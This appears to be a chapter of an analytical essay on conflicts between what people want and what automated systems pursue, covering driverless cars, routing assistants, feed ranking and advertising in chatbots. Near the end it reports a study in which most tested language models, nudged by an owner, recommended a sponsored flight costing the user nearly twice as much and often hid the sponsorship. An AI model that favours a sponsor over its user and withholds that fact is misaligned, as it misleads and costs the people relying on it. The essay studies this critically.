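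Two games from economics measure how people respond. In the Trust Game, an investor decides how much money to hand to a trustee. The money grows before it reaches the trustee, who decides how much to give back. Suppose the investor has £10 and hands over £6, which doubles to £12. If the trustee returns £7, the investor finishes with £11. Researchers treat the £6 as a measure of trust and the £7 as a measure of trustworthiness. Li points out that generosity or a dislike of inequality can also affect these amounts, and that the players have no common goal.

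In the Threshold Public Goods Game, players contribute to a project that goes ahead only if the contributions reach a set total. Suppose two players have £10 each, the project needs £12, and it pays each of them £10 if it goes ahead. If both contribute £6, each finishes with £14. If one contributes only £2 and the other contributes the other £10, the first finishes with £18 and the second with £10, no better off than without the project. The players have to coordinate to reach £12, but their interests conflict over how to divide it.

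Li combined features of both games in a simulated space mission, so that an AI teammate could let people down by performing badly or contributing too little to the team.

### Whether software can cooperate

This approach assigns payoffs to the program, as if it had something to gain. One could object that software has no interests, so it can neither sacrifice them nor cooperate. Lee and See said that automation does not trust people in return. Chiou also cites Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who argue that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore reject them as teammates.

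Chiou responds by defining cooperation in terms of what the parties do. An action is cooperative if it benefits the group but disadvantages the party who takes it, and reciprocity requires no particular mental attitude. The tables require even less, only a program whose choices favour one party's outcomes. A program set to maximise the number of patients treated at its own hospital will keep its nurse whether or not it has desires, so the scheduler faces the same four cells as she would with a selfish colleague.

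Engineers already model machines in this way. In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, Soltanian and Zhang give the person and the robot each an objective function, a formula for what that party's choices aim at. The two may not know each other's formulas. "General-sum" means that one side's gain need not be the other's loss, as in the lending table.

The objection still affects how much the scheduler can learn from a strain test. When the program lends a nurse, the burden falls on its hospital's patients and owner, so the loan is evidence about the settings somebody chose for the program. A human colleague who has lent nurses for years may feel some loyalty, but the program's owner can change its settings overnight, which would make the scheduler's record of past loans a poor guide to its next answer.

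## Automated vehicles with several parties to serve

A taxi driver who sees someone waiting at a crossing weighs her passenger's hurry against the pedestrian's wait, usually without thinking about it. The designers of a driverless taxi make much of that decision in advance. Their choices affect five parties, compared with two in the hospital tables: the passenger, the fleet operator, the manufacturer, other road users and the city that manages the street. These parties' interests conflict in different ways from one decision to the next.

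| Decision | Example | Who tends to gain | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slowing down past a school | Children, manufacturer | Passenger, fleet operator |
| Route | Using a residential street to avoid a queue | Passenger, fleet operator | Residents, city |
| Caution | Stopping in the lane when the software is unsure | Manufacturer | Everyone stuck behind |
| Yielding | Letting a pedestrian cross between junctions | Pedestrian | Passenger, fleet operator |
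| Crash risk | Moving towards oncoming traffic to give a cyclist room | Cyclist | Passenger |

Volvo and Google promised to accept liability for any collisions involving their vehicles, according to the Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*. A manufacturer that pays for collisions has a reason to make its cars cautious, but a fleet operator that earns money by the trip has a reason to make them drive faster.

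A car can also do exactly what its passenger asks and still cause trouble for everyone else. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Adam Millard-Ball describes a spectator leaving a Super Bowl who tells her car to reach the kerb just as she does. The car circles the block and drives the last stretch as slowly as it can. One such car would be annoying, but if all 70,000 spectators gave the same instruction, the streets would jam.

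### Two forces on one steering wheel

Most cars with some automation still have a person at the wheel, and the software's choices may conflict with the driver's before they affect anyone outside the car. Designers can have the driver and the automation take turns (traded control) or work on the same task at once (shared control). In one kind of shared control, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the software has calculated, and the driver can feel the force and overpower it.

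De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink disagree in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022) about whether drivers should share control of the steering with the automation. Abbink argues that the forces the automation applies to the steering wheel keep drivers involved and let them feel what it is about to do. He cites a simulator study in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who were sharing control stayed on the road, while those who had handed over the steering took it back too late.

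De Winter replies that shared control leads to conflict. The software may plan to overtake while the driver means to stay in her lane, or the other way round, so they try to turn the wheel in opposite directions. If she turns it left with a force of 3 units and the motor turns it right with a force of 2, the car moves left as if she had applied a force of only 1. Software can try to predict what she wants, but de Winter points out that no such prediction is perfect, so some conflicts are inevitable. Drivers who find them annoying may switch the system off.

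A driver can tell from the force on the wheel that the software has calculated a different path, but not why. Suppose she wants to overtake a lorry and the motor resists. The software may have detected a motorcycle in her blind spot. In that case, she and the software share the goal of getting past the lorry without a crash and differ only over how and when. But if she drives for a delivery company that has set the software to save fuel by staying behind lorries, their goals conflict. The motor may push with the same force in both cases.

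Learning can help with the first kind of conflict. Abbink describes controllers that use a driver's corrections to update the path they steer towards, so a driver who likes to take bends a little wide doesn't have to keep fighting the wheel. Even if the delivery company's software learned that its driver wants to overtake, it would still resist her, because the company wants to save fuel.

De Winter also cites a simulator experiment in which drivers averaged 113.3 kilometres an hour with shared steering and 105.7 without it. They seem to have responded to the added safety by driving faster. The researchers prevented the increase by weakening the steering forces above a certain speed. Drivers and designers presumably both wanted a safe journey, but they gave different weights to arriving early, and the designers used the steering to enforce their own priorities.

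### Two roads into town

The navigation assistant in the opening section delayed its driver by seven minutes to benefit someone else. The next case, also invented, involves no advertiser, and nobody makes money from it.

A hundred drivers travel into town every morning by one of two roads. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B is shorter but gets congested, so its travel time is 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. If 50 drivers use it, the trip takes 30 minutes.

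Drivers who choose their own route all take road B, because it is never slower than road A and is faster as long as anyone else is on road A. But when everyone takes road B, it takes 60 minutes, the same as road A.

Now suppose that every driver follows one assistant, which predicts travel times perfectly and aims for the lowest average. If $x$ is the share of drivers on road B, the average time in minutes is

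$$T(x)=60(1-x)+60x\cdot x=60(1-x+x^2)$$

The average is lowest when $x$ is one half. The assistant therefore sends 50 drivers by road A, which takes 60 minutes, and 50 by road B, which takes 30, for an average of 45 minutes.

Any one driver on road A could save 29.4 minutes by ignoring the assistant and switching to road B, which would then carry 51 drivers and take 30.6 minutes. But the 50 drivers already on road B would each lose 0.6 minutes, or 30 minutes in total, which is slightly more than the driver who switched would gain.

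Her trip takes 60 minutes, as it did under free choice, while half the drivers are now much better off. The assistant's predictions are exact, so a better map or more traffic data would not shorten her trip. She can only complain about how the assistant divides the time saved. If it sent each driver by road A one day and road B the next, everyone would average 45 minutes instead of 60, but she would still have a reason to disobey on the mornings it gave her the slower road.

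The conflict is greater when only some drivers use the assistant. Suppose 40 of the 100 drivers subscribe, and the other 60 choose for themselves and take road B. The right instructions now depend on whose time the company running the assistant wants to save.

| Goal of the assistant | Subscribers sent by A | Subscribers sent by B | Subscribers' average | Other drivers' time | Average for all 100 |
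|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest road for each subscriber | 0 | 40 | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Lowest average for subscribers | 20 | 20 | 54 min | 48 min | 50.4 min |
| Lowest average for everyone | 40 | 0 | 60 min | 36 min | 45.6 min |

A city would prefer the last row, but subscribers gain nothing from it, while other drivers save 24 minutes each. A company that served the city this way would have trouble keeping its customers, who could get the faster road by cancelling. Even the middle row, which is best for subscribers as a group, benefits other drivers more than subscribers.

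In Li's terms, a subscriber who expected the assistant to find her own fastest road may feel that it has violated her trust in its purpose, even though it performed flawlessly. The example shows that a conflict can exist without a fault in the machine, but travel times on real roads are less neat, so it can't tell us how many minutes anyone would lose in practice.

### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

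In the routing case, the assistant asks some people to give up time for others. Researchers have also surveyed people about whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save others. The best-known surveys are the six that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. They surveyed US residents online between June and November 2015, with samples of 182, 451, 259, 267, 376 and 393 people, and paid each participant 25 cents.

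In the first survey, 76 percent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23 percent on average approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to approve of one. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with another person, in some cases a relative. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and a family member was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median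 of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

Bonnefon and his co-authors recognised this as a social dilemma, with the same temptation as in the lending table. Everyone may be safer if all cars minimise deaths, but each buyer is safer in a car that gives priority to protecting her. A law could require all cars to minimise deaths, but participants disliked that as well. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

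A law of this kind could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents by putting people off a safer technology. Suppose automated cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and a rule requiring them to sacrifice passengers would prevent 10 more. If the rule delayed the cars by a single year, it would take a thousand years to make up the loss. The argument depends on the rule actually causing a delay, and the gap between 59 and 21 is weak evidence for that because nobody in the surveys was spending any money. Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap reflects opinion on a very new public issue and may not last.

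Critics also doubt that the situations in the surveys are likely to happen. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, because they may not adequately reflect real situations. Bonnefon's group concede that such cases appear unlikely, but reply that even rare events will occur with millions of cars on the road, and that programmers have to decide what the car would do. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) adds that a car with four passengers would have to endanger at least four pedestrians before sacrificing its passengers could make sense. Such cases would therefore be rarer for families than for people driving alone, though most cars carry only one person.

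Later work supports part of the result. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people at the wheel of a car in virtual reality and made them choose whom to hit. Most spared the greater number, and the other factors the researchers varied, including a self-sacrifice condition, had limited influence. This fits the moral judgements in the surveys, though the study didn't replicate them. The experiment also didn't test the gap between approving of a car and buying it, because participants weren't choosing a car to buy.

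The surveys also described certain death, whereas driving mostly involves small risks. On an ordinary journey, for example, a car overtaking a cyclist can leave more room by moving closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose this lowers the cyclist's chance of dying by 2 in a billion and raises the passenger's by 1 in a billion. A car designed to minimise expected deaths would move over, but one designed to put its passenger first would not.

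### Playing chicken at the crossing

Millard-Ball studied a milder conflict, over who goes first when a pedestrian wants to cross. He compared it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The payoffs have the same pattern as in Hawk-Dove.

Today a pedestrian usually yields to a car, even when she has the right of way, because she has much more to lose and the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. An automated car will have no such driver, and its designers will have programmed it to obey the law and avoid hitting people. A pedestrian who knows this can step out in front of it.

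Whether a pedestrian steps out in front of a car depends on how confident she is that it will stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting would take her 10 seconds and that she considers being hit as bad as losing 100 million seconds, or about three years. If one human driver in 100,000 would fail to stop, stepping out has an expected loss of 1,000 seconds, so she waits. If only one automated car in 100 million would fail to stop, the expected loss is 1 second, so she crosses. A safer car therefore has to stop more often, because pedestrians who trust it step out in front of it.

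Millard-Ball imagines the consequences in 2050, with gridlock in Manhattan and children playing basketball on residential streets. Passengers might abandon slow cars and walk or cycle. Planners could respond by fencing off the pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving the streets to pedestrians.

Engineers have proposed making the cars less predictable. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a controller that treats each encounter with a pedestrian as a series of small games, choosing every half second whether to keep going or slow down. The car becomes more likely to slow as it and the pedestrian get closer, but there is always some chance that it will keep going, so pedestrians can't count on it to stop. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat need not be a collision, since a car that comes uncomfortably close may be enough of a deterrent.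 Even so, a designer who uses this method deliberately exposes pedestrians to some risk or discomfort to save passengers time.

### Do people exploit cautious cars?

Millard-Ball's argument is a thought experiment, and the evidence for it is mixed. In an online experiment for *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), people bullied an automated car over right of way in a simplified driving task. They bullied it again much less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. However, the participants could not be hurt, and fear of injury is what holds real pedestrians back.

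For *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), a study of 67 people, Stanford researchers hid a driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat and had him drive up to a crosswalk and around a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported that they saw no driver, yet they dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. However, they had the right of way at the crosswalk and met the car unexpectedly, so they had no chance to learn how far they could take advantage of it.

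Surveys and simulations differ on how willing people are to cross in front of automated vehicles. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians and automated trucks, summarises several earlier experiments. In one, 60 people in virtual reality hesitated before crossing in front of automated cars and took longer to cross. In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents said they were more willing to cross in front of an automated car than a human-driven one in risky situations. Perhaps people feel bolder when answering a questionnaire than when standing at a real or virtual kerb.

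Soni and Fox's own experiment used a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times, and the pedestrian went first in 57 percent of the encounters in which the two were on course to meet. For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres a second, and participants had to take tiny steps to match it. Their behaviour fitted a model in which a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds, so the result can't reflect how people value being hit by a car on a road. The vehicle also didn't always give way, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a vehicle that always gives way.

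A passenger on board could cut the vehicle's power at any moment, and had to do so three times. The participants in those cases said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would not have been so aggressive without this safeguard. They took more risks when they were sure that something would stop the vehicle, as Millard-Ball's argument predicts.

The largest body of evidence concerns drivers. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings from cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company, to compare 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of another human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymos and 9.57 metres for human-driven cars. The difference remained when they compared cars moving at similar speeds.

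Drivers may be taking advantage of the Waymo, or they may have noticed that it brakes reliably and so need less room to feel safe. The size of the effect is also doubtful. Waymo cars keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which may itself encourage drivers to pull in. Gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were less common in front of a Waymo (9.1 percent against 14.4 percent). The preprint also gives a median minimum distance of 12.1 metres for the whole manoeuvre, which is hard to reconcile with a median gap of 7.58 metres at one moment during it.

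### Robotaxis and people who never chose them

The crossing game assumes that an automated car will stop for a pedestrian. In late 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, reported that Waymo's cars often didn't stop for him. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes his account of stepping onto a marked crosswalk he used on his way to work, looking at the approaching car and watching it go past. He filmed more than a dozen such cases in a week.

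Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* reports that Waymo also said a car might not stop if the cars beside it weren't yielding. Fowler answered that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

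Accuracy is part of the problem, as Waymo's first explanation suggests, but designers must also decide how much weight to give each person's time, and a more accurate prediction would not settle which weight is right. Suppose the software estimates a 60 percent chance that a man at the kerb wants to cross. Stopping would delay the passenger by 8 seconds, and driving on would delay the man by 20 seconds if he did want to cross. Leaving aside the law and the risk of a collision, the man's expected delay if the car drives on is 12 seconds, so the car will stop if everyone's time is weighted equally. If the designers count a pedestrian's time at half the value of a passenger's, his expected delay counts as 6 seconds and the car drives on.

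Phil Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the cars should stop conspicuously because this might encourage human drivers to do the same. Like the subscribers on road A, Waymo's passengers would then lose time so that traffic works better for others. Fowler's family concluded instead that "the safest place around an autonomous vehicle is inside it". We can't tell how common the problem is from one reporter's experience at a crosswalk, but Waymo's reply confirms that the software was sometimes meant not to stop.

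Other people complain that driverless cars stop too much. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes someone who saw them stop at a green light on Hyde Street, in San Francisco, while ambulances were trying to pass. Another person waited 20 minutes behind a stationary car that was also holding up a bus. These comments come from people with a grievance, so they don't show how often this happens. When the software is unsure, stopping may well be the safest choice for the passenger and the manufacturer, but it can delay people on a bus or in an ambulance.

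Steady driving can cause difficulties too. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a turning vehicle, 9 of which involved automated vehicles. Human drivers often slowed early, which pedestrians could read as an offer to let them cross. The automated cars kept a smoother speed, which is probably more comfortable for passengers, but some pedestrians kept slowing down even though the car had made no sudden movement.

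The National Academies committee cites research on "incidental" users, who have to deal with a technology without being its customers and may trust it differently from the people it serves. Most measures of trust in automation don't fit them. A passenger who dislikes how a robotaxi drives can take a different taxi next time. Misuse and disuse describe mistakes in choosing whether to use automation, but a pedestrian at a crosswalk doesn't get that choice. She can only step out and rely on the car to stop, or wait for it to pass.

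## Recommender systems that serve users and platforms

Someone who opens a video app has chosen to use it and can close it, unlike the pedestrian at the crosswalk. The app picks her videos with a recommender system, a program that selects a few items for each user from far more than she could look through. She may want a recipe for tonight or half an hour of amusement. The company that runs the app wants revenue, often from advertisers, and the people who make the videos want an audience.

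### How a feed chooses

Each time a user opens her feed, a social media site's recommender gathers candidate posts, perhaps a thousand recent ones from accounts she follows or might like. For each post, it predicts what she would do, such as click, reply or watch to the end. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Then it records what she does and uses the record for its next predictions.

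In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

In a recommender system, the weights can matter more than the predictions. In a hypothetical system where a like always counts as 1 point, the company can decide how much a reply counts.

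| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Insult aimed at a politician | 5% | 8% | 0.13 | 0.85 |

The prediction step leaves out the user's own goal. The site cannot measure whether a post was worth the user's time, so its designers use behaviour they can count instead, such as replies, with an angry reply counting as much as a grateful one.

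Other people's goals enter the system at different points. The company sets the weights, and it usually tests several versions of the algorithm on live users and keeps the one that brings back the most users. Creators learn what ranks well and make more of it, which changes the pool of candidate posts. Advertisers buy places among the ranked posts, so every extra minute of scrolling gives the company more to sell. The behaviour data also reflect the program's earlier choices, since the user can click only on what it has shown her.

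### A bad goal or a bad reading

Suppose a user watches videos until one in the morning and regrets it. The company's goal may conflict with hers, if it expected her to regret it and kept her watching to show her more advertising. Or the company may have misread her behaviour, concluding from three hours of viewing that she was enjoying herself.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study the second case in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

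Their model splits the user into an impulsive self, which wants one more video, and a considered self, which weighs the evening as a whole. Each video is worth $\bar v$ on average to the considered self, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ spent on something else. After each video there is a chance $q$ that the considered self still wants more. There is also a chance $p$ that the video hooks the impulsive self, which then plays the next one automatically. The expected number of videos $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are

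$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first part of each formula covers the videos she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. She foresees all this and stays away only if $S$ would be negative.

For example, if a video is worth 1.5, the alternative is worth 1, and $q$ is 0.9, she wants ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each. The company can see only the middle column.

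| Chance $p$ that a video hooks her | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | She stops visiting | 0 |

A session of 14 videos can also be good for her. If the company improves its selection so that she wants 14 videos instead of 10, and none of them hooks her, she gains 7. That is seven times her benefit in the third row, for the same viewing time.

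Gripping videos can also be good for her. If better videos are harder to stop watching, so that each one's value rises by 0.4 times $p$, her benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that engagement can be a good guide for some content but a bad one for other content, and that the company can't tell which kind it has from session length alone.

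A company that mistook viewing for enjoyment would raise $p$ to five-sixths, where the user watches the most and gains nothing, and so would a company that cared only about viewing time. The user therefore can't infer bad intentions from a bad feed. A change of owner might not help either, because even a charity that re-ranked her feed from her clicks would have the same misleading data. Asking her whether the evening was well spent would help the well-meaning company, but a company that cared only about viewing time would have no reason to act on her answer.

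The model is theoretical, and it assumes a user who is unusually good at predicting how she will spend her evenings. It also treats what she wants on reflection as what she really wants, which is a choice about which human goals a system should match.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected with what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including how angry each tweet's author sounded, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

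The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the average engagement-ranked tweet scores higher than about 68 percent of the chronological ones.

| Effect of engagement ranking | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
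| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row is more favorable to Twitter than the others. Overall, people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier. But they liked its political choices less than the political tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend longer on the site with the engagement timeline, so the company would not have detected this dislike by measuring viewing time.

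The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered a single point in time. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

### Changing real feeds

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested how different rankings affect people over months, which an audit of posts can't show. From September 2024 to February 2025, they ran an experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter), using a browser extension that rearranged posts before they reached the screen. They randomly assigned each person to the ordinary feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate or thoughtful posts up, and another did the same while moving insults and outrage down. The other three added reliable news, replaced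 political posts with ones that supporters of both parties might value, or showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The gap had been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking was not the best possible one for holding people's attention, since rankings built for another purpose kept them there longer.

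These effects are small, and only three of the ten preregistered outcomes changed significantly. The polarisation result passed the usual significance threshold, which a treatment with no effect would pass by chance one time in twenty. This result is more credible because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and because a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, published in 2025, found a similar drop of 2.1 points. Earlier experiments run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation, though they tested different changes, such as removing reshared posts.

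The third outcome to change was the participants' experience of the sites, which got slightly worse, mostly for those who received added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Calmer politics was the researchers' goal and perhaps society's, but participants had not necessarily opened Facebook for that. Those whose experience got worse were like the drivers whom the assistant sends down the slower road for everyone's benefit.

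### Do clicks, surveys or return visits track value?

Platforms can reasonably reply that people rarely spend hours on something they find worthless, and that dissatisfied users can leave. This reply relies on what economists call revealed preference, or inferring what people want from what they choose. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the inference works well when no video hooks the impulsive self. Users' small overall preference for Twitter's engagement timeline is also some evidence for it.

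The freedom to leave gives users only limited protection. The viewer in the example stays away only if visiting would leave her worse off, so the company can reduce her benefit from 5 to 1 without losing her. On a site where her friends organise their lives, the company could reduce it further, because she would lose more than the videos by leaving.

Long-term retention is a better signal than session length, because people are more likely to think before opening an app than before letting the next video play. Milli and colleagues describe one system that tries to learn what users value from when they come back. But a return visit shows only that the user expected some benefit, since they would return for a small benefit as readily as for a large one. Notifications and habit can also bring people back without much thought. Retention also takes time to measure. Stray and colleagues cite industry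 experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a two-week trial could record a reaction that doesn't last.

Another option is to ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each participant by whether the person wanted more like them. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A pool of twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, may have contained few civil posts from opponents.

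Another practical problem with surveys is that few users answer them, so a company must guess everyone else's answers from behaviour. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) proposes setting the weights for people's feeds from one questionnaire about their general values, which requires less of them. In one of its experiments, 141 participants compared pairs of feeds and tried to tell which one the researchers had ranked by a particular value, but recognising a value in a feed doesn't show that a person benefits from it.

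The evidence favours combining these signals, for instance by counting clicks only where they predict what users say they want. That would correct a well-meaning company's mistakes but would not change what the company is paid for.

### Assistants paid for by advertisers

The same conflict now arises in chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

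OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company labels ads and keeps them visually separate from answers. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Users on the more expensive plans see no ads, and users on the free plan can opt out if they accept fewer messages. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model infers what the user wants from several messages and runs an auction for the ad space.

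Anthropic has said that its assistant, Claude, will carry no advertising. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertisers would explore possible causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertisers would also have to consider whether there was something to sell her. Anthropic argues that even separate, labelled advertisements give a company a reason to prolong conversations, although the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the argument also suits its commercial position.

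The two companies' claims are compatible. OpenAI could stop advertisers from influencing its answers and still have the same incentive as a video app, because it would profit when people chat for longer. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. One would expect that result whether the answers were unaffected or had changed in ways that users couldn't detect.

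### When the answer itself is for sale

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot's answers are not kept separate from advertising. They used an imaginary flight-booking assistant whose owner earns commission from certain airlines. Its instructions encouraged the language model to favour those airlines but did not order it to. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much to the user.

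Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among leading models, the rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

To separate the two interests, Wu and colleagues describe the model's choice by a formula like those that engineers write for driving programs:

$$U_{\text{agent}}=\beta\,U_{\text{user}}+\gamma\,U_{\text{company}}$$

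The user's part is the value of the flight minus the share of her wealth that the ticket costs, and the company's part is its usual profit plus the commission. An extra $240 for a ticket is 24 percent of the wealth of someone with $1,000 but 0.24 percent for someone with $100,000. Most models responded more to this burden on the user than to the size of the commission, but they had a strong general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. In the main experiment, they recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

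In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline, but many models brought up the sponsored flight. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65 percent of the time, as judged by another language model. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

The experiment shows how models behave when an owner steers them, which is not what OpenAI says it does. Its exact percentages also deserve some caution, because *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated part of the study, warns that such rates are hard to reproduce from a written description alone. The paper also tested four short requests that users could add to their questions. The best one cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold across ten open-source models and eliminated them in two from OpenAI. So the models could give the cheaper answer, but users have to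 suspect a sponsor before they think to add such a request.

Engineers are already working on subtler methods than an instruction. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction in which brands compete for a stronger presence in the model's text. The auction weighs the user's benefit alongside revenue, so a brand pays more if promoting it makes the answer worse, but the platform still decides how much weight the user's benefit gets. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) points out that platforms must mark where they insert advertisements. A slight preference for one brand that runs through three paragraphs is much harder to label than a box under the answer.

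Better models will not remove the conflict between users and platforms. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of a chatbot company that sells both advertising and subscriptions, the capability that makes an assistant useful can also make its advertising more valuable. Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors in the United States, according to the same paper. PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) that OpenAI is looking for "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. Reuters reports in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* that the company began testing agents sponsored by businesses in September.

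### What the user cannot check

The operator of Lee and Moray's juice plant knew the plant's purpose and could compare its output with its input after every trial. A person using a feed or a chatbot lacks both kinds of information. The system's weights are a trade secret, and the company can change them overnight without changing anything the user sees on the screen.

Ordinary quality tests don't help a user much in judging whether a system serves her or the platform. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a chatbot to work advertisements into its answers lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2 percent. Comparing results with a friend isn't much better, because the differences could honestly reflect their different tastes. Complaining is also awkward when the company can point out that she clicked on everything it showed her.

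Above all, a user rarely sees what a system that worked only for her would have given her. Suppose a woman who sleeps badly asks an assistant for help, buys the mattress it recommends and sleeps well. She has reached her goal and has good reason to trust the assistant next time. But perhaps she only needed to stop drinking coffee after lunch, and an assistant that worked only for her might have told her so.

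## Which human goals a system should match

Even an assistant without a sponsor would have to work out what the woman who sleeps badly wants. She asked for help sleeping, likes the idea of a new mattress, and would sleep best if she gave up afternoon coffee, which she doesn't want to do. An assistant that matches one of these goals may not match the others.

Researchers also mean different things when they call a system aligned. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what a system should match. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six possibilities, and a system could respond to the same request very differently depending on which one it matches.

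### One request, six answers

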